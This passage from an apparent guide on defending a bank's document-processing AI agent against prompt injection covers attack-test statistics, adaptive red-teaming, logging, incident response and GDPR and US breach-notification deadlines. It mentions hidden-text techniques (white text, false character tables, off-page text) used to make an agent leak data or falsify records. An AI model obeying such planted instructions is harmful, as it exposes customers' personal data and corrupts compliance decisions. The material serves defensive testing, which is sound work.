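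Simple code can't score some free-text answers. For these, *Beyond Instruction Override* extracts the relevant field, such as the text of emails to one recipient, asks a separate model a yes-or-no question about it three times, and takes the majority answer. Ostrey should check a sample of these judgements by hand. The scoring also treats a check that crashes as false, so a crash in the check for a successful attack would look like a safe run. Ostrey should instead list crashes separately and repeat those runs.

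Zhou advises organisations to decide in advance what test result blocks a release, but doesn't propose thresholds. Nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations. Ostrey could refuse to launch if even one marker leaves the system or one forbidden action succeeds, because ordinary code is supposed to prevent both. Wrong findings need a numerical limit, with a stricter one for facts that can change a rating. Zhou suggests following the test with a shadow deployment, in which the system runs alongside the existing process and nobody acts on its answers.

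### How many trials are enough

Suppose Ostrey runs 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. After n trials with no successful attack, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a successful attack. If one attack succeeds, Ostrey needs 473 trials in total, not 300, to support an upper limit of 1%.

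The limit applies to the tested attacks as a group. If the 300 trials are split equally among five aims, each aim has only 60 trials and a limit of about 5%. To get a 1% limit for falsification alone, the bank needs 300 falsification attempts.

Repeated runs of the same file add less evidence than they seem to, because in Liu and Ming's tests a trick usually worked on a service nearly every time or not at all. If Ostrey's system is similarly consistent, 30 files run ten times each provide about as much evidence as 30 trials, and the upper limit on the attack success rate is 9.5%. The bank should use most of its test runs on different files and wordings. A few repeats still help to show whether an attack works reliably, though Liu and Ming calculate that eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%.

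Small losses of accuracy are also hard to measure. Suppose that, across 300 clean files, the safeguards turn nine right answers wrong and three wrong answers right, a net loss of two percentage points. If the safeguards had no effect on overall accuracy, each of those 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Ostrey would need to test more files before concluding that the safeguards reduce accuracy.

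These calculations don't cover attacks outside the test set. The failure of 300 attacks that used white text is no evidence that an attack using a font with a false character table would also fail. A bank also can't draw a random sample of the attacks that suppliers will invent next year.

### Testing against people who adapt

Ostrey should therefore also pay skilled testers to attack the system. The testers should know the bank's instructions, filters and extraction software, and revise their files after each failure. Zhou describes a two-stage process in which testers explore until they find attacks that work, then turn some of them into permanent test cases. The 3/n rule doesn't apply here, because each attempt builds on the previous ones. Ostrey should instead record which goals the testers reached and how many attempts each took.

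A second exercise would come closer to Tavelin's position. The testers would practice on the same commercial model through their own account, then submit one file to Ostrey's system without seeing its answer. Comparing the results of the two exercises would show how much protection the bank gets from keeping its setup private.

### When to test again

Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed set of cases whenever the model, its provider, the prompts, the retrieval ranking or a large part of the document store changes. Ostrey should also rerun them when the file reader, connectors or permissions change. A new provider might require the full set and new adaptive attacks, while a small change to a prompt might require only part of the set. Published results for a new model can't replace these tests, because they don't cover the bank's software.

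A version change can alter how a service reads files. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 of Liu and Ming's gaps and GPT-5.5 exposed only 18, because the newer service no longer passed on some text that was tiny, flattened or off the page. A later version might expose more gaps.

Vendors may change a file reader without telling customers. Liu and Ming built a four-page file that produced a different combination of extracted text in each of their 16 PDF processing stacks. Ostrey could upload a similar file every night and compare the result with the previous night's. A difference would be a reason for the bank to test again, though it wouldn't reliably identify the new software. The nightly check should include a 150-page version, because a service may handle long files differently.

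### What to log

After an attack, investigators have to reconstruct what the model read and what happened next. Zhou recommends testing both that logs mask sensitive content and that they retain enough detail for an investigation. Ostrey can meet both aims by dividing the details of each event between its general log and its restricted store:

| Event | General log | Restricted store |
|---|---|---|
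| File arrives | Document number, source, time, reader version, warnings | Original file and extracted text |
| Search | User, case, numbers of the documents returned | Question and passages |
| Model call | Versions of the model and the bank's instructions | Full context and answer |
| Tool request | Tool, whether code allowed it, which rule applied | Recipient, message and attachments |
| Approval | Approver, time, decision | What the approver saw |
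| Saved output | Its document number and those of its sources | The output itself |

The general log can still reveal secrets. If it records that code blocked a search for a suspicious-activity report, anyone reading the log can tell that the report exists. Entries about the most secret files should therefore go in the restricted store, and file names should be handled with the same care. After each acceptance test, Ostrey should search the general log for markers.

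The system should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the restricted store should record everyone who opens it. Ostrey can also store a fingerprint of each text, a short code calculated from it, to show later that nobody has altered the text. The calculation should use a secret key, or someone could recover a short secret from its fingerprint by trying every possibility.

If investigators give a log containing the planted text to an assistant with tools, the attack may work again.

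### What to do when someone suspects an attack

Suppose that on a Monday morning an analyst notices the conflicting expiry dates in Tavelin's file. Ostrey should respond in this order:

1. **Stop outward actions.** Switch off the agent's email, web access and register entries, and cancel queued messages. Leave the logs running. Don't tell Tavelin yet, since that could prompt someone to destroy evidence.
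2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the original file, the extracted text, the relevant part of the index, the assistant's memory and the logs. Record the versions of the model and file reader. Ask the provider to keep its own records, which it may otherwise delete within days. Only then remove the file from the live system.
3. **Find everything the file reached.** List every session that retrieved it and every document those sessions produced. Then list the sessions that read *those* documents, and continue until no new ones appear. Search extracted text for the planted wording too, because a copy may be invisible on the page and missing from the log.
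4. **Redo the affected decisions.** Put pending contracts and ratings on hold, starting with those that would be hardest to undo. Review each case again from verified evidence, in a new session or by hand. Include decisions that look right, because the model may have left something out.
5. **Establish what left.** Compare what the model had in its context with every message, file and web request it produced. Ask the vendor for its network records if its servers could have sent the data.

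A second team should start the fifth step, looking for leaked data, as soon as the evidence is safe. It shouldn't wait for the fourth step to finish, because redoing decisions may take weeks and the deadlines for reporting a breach are set in hours.

That team should distinguish three possible findings: data left, the records show that none did, or the records are inconclusive. An empty log is evidence that no data left only if it covers the route the data would have taken. Ostrey's firewall records, for instance, can't show what left from a vendor's servers. If the records are inconclusive, the bank should assess what the model could have sent and who could have received it.

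Once the investigation ends, the planted file should join the permanent test set with its real names and secrets replaced.

### An attempt, a wrong finding or a data breach

Planted text in a file doesn't necessarily mean that the bank has suffered a data breach:

| What happened | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted injection | The intake check finds hidden instructions before any model reads them | Keep the evidence and question the supplier; no personal-data breach |
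| Wrong finding | The register lists Tavelin's certificate as current | Correct the register and redo the decision; normally no personal-data breach, because the fact concerns a company |
| Personal-data breach | The agent emails Tavelin the passport details of another supplier's owner | Assess the risk to that person and the duty to notify |

One event can belong in more than one row. The GDPR's definition of a personal-data breach covers unlawful alteration as well as disclosure, if it results from a breach of security. If planted text made an agent overwrite an owner's date of birth, and a sanctions check then missed him, the event might be both a wrong finding and a personal-data breach. The case for a breach would be much weaker if the false date appeared only in a draft that nobody saved.

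A leak can also be serious without involving personal data. If Tavelin's audit report reaches a competitor, their confidentiality agreement may require Ostrey to tell Tavelin.

### Notification deadlines

Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires an organisation to report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the organisation reports late, it must explain the delay. It can send the details in stages, and it must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

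An AI provider that processes the data on Ostrey's behalf must tell the bank about a breach without undue delay. Article 34, *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* (2016), requires the bank to tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

The 72 hours start when Ostrey becomes aware of a breach. According to the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, that means being reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The conflicting dates on Monday morning don't provide that certainty. If Ostrey finds in the logs at 4 p.m. that day that the agent emailed someone's passport details to Tavelin, the period ends at 4 p.m. on Thursday. Ostrey can't gain time by delaying the search, because the GDPR also expects organisations to be able to establish promptly whether a breach has occurred.

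US banks have a shorter deadline, but it covers a narrower set of incidents. Under the federal regulators' computer-security incident rule, a bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a "notification incident" has occurred. This is an incident that has actually harmed an information system or its data, and that has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, the bank's services to a large share of its customers, a major business line, or operations important to US financial stability.

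| Rule | Who must notify whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Ostrey tells the data protection authority | Personal-data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The AI provider tells Ostrey | Personal-data breach | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Ostrey tells the people affected | Likely high risk to them | Without undue delay |
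| US incident rule | Ostrey tells its main federal regulator | Material disruption, actual or reasonably likely | 36 hours after determining that it has occurred |
| US incident rule | A service provider tells Ostrey | Material disruption to its services for four hours or more, actual or reasonably likely | As soon as possible |

One email containing passport details might therefore require a GDPR report but no report under the US incident rule. An attack that made Ostrey shut down customer payments could require both reports. Other duties may apply, such as those under US state data breach laws.

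If the leaked data include a suspicious-activity report, telling one of the people it names about the leak could reveal that the report exists. Ostrey's lawyers should contact FinCEN and the bank's regulator immediately, and settle the wording of any notice before it goes out.

The GDPR deadline for reporting breaches may change, but Ostrey should plan for the current 72 hours until a new law takes effect. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (June 2026) describes a draft that would allow 96 hours and require reports to the authority only for breaches likely to cause high risk. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on a negotiating position on the wider package. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks on the final law can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on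 its own position.
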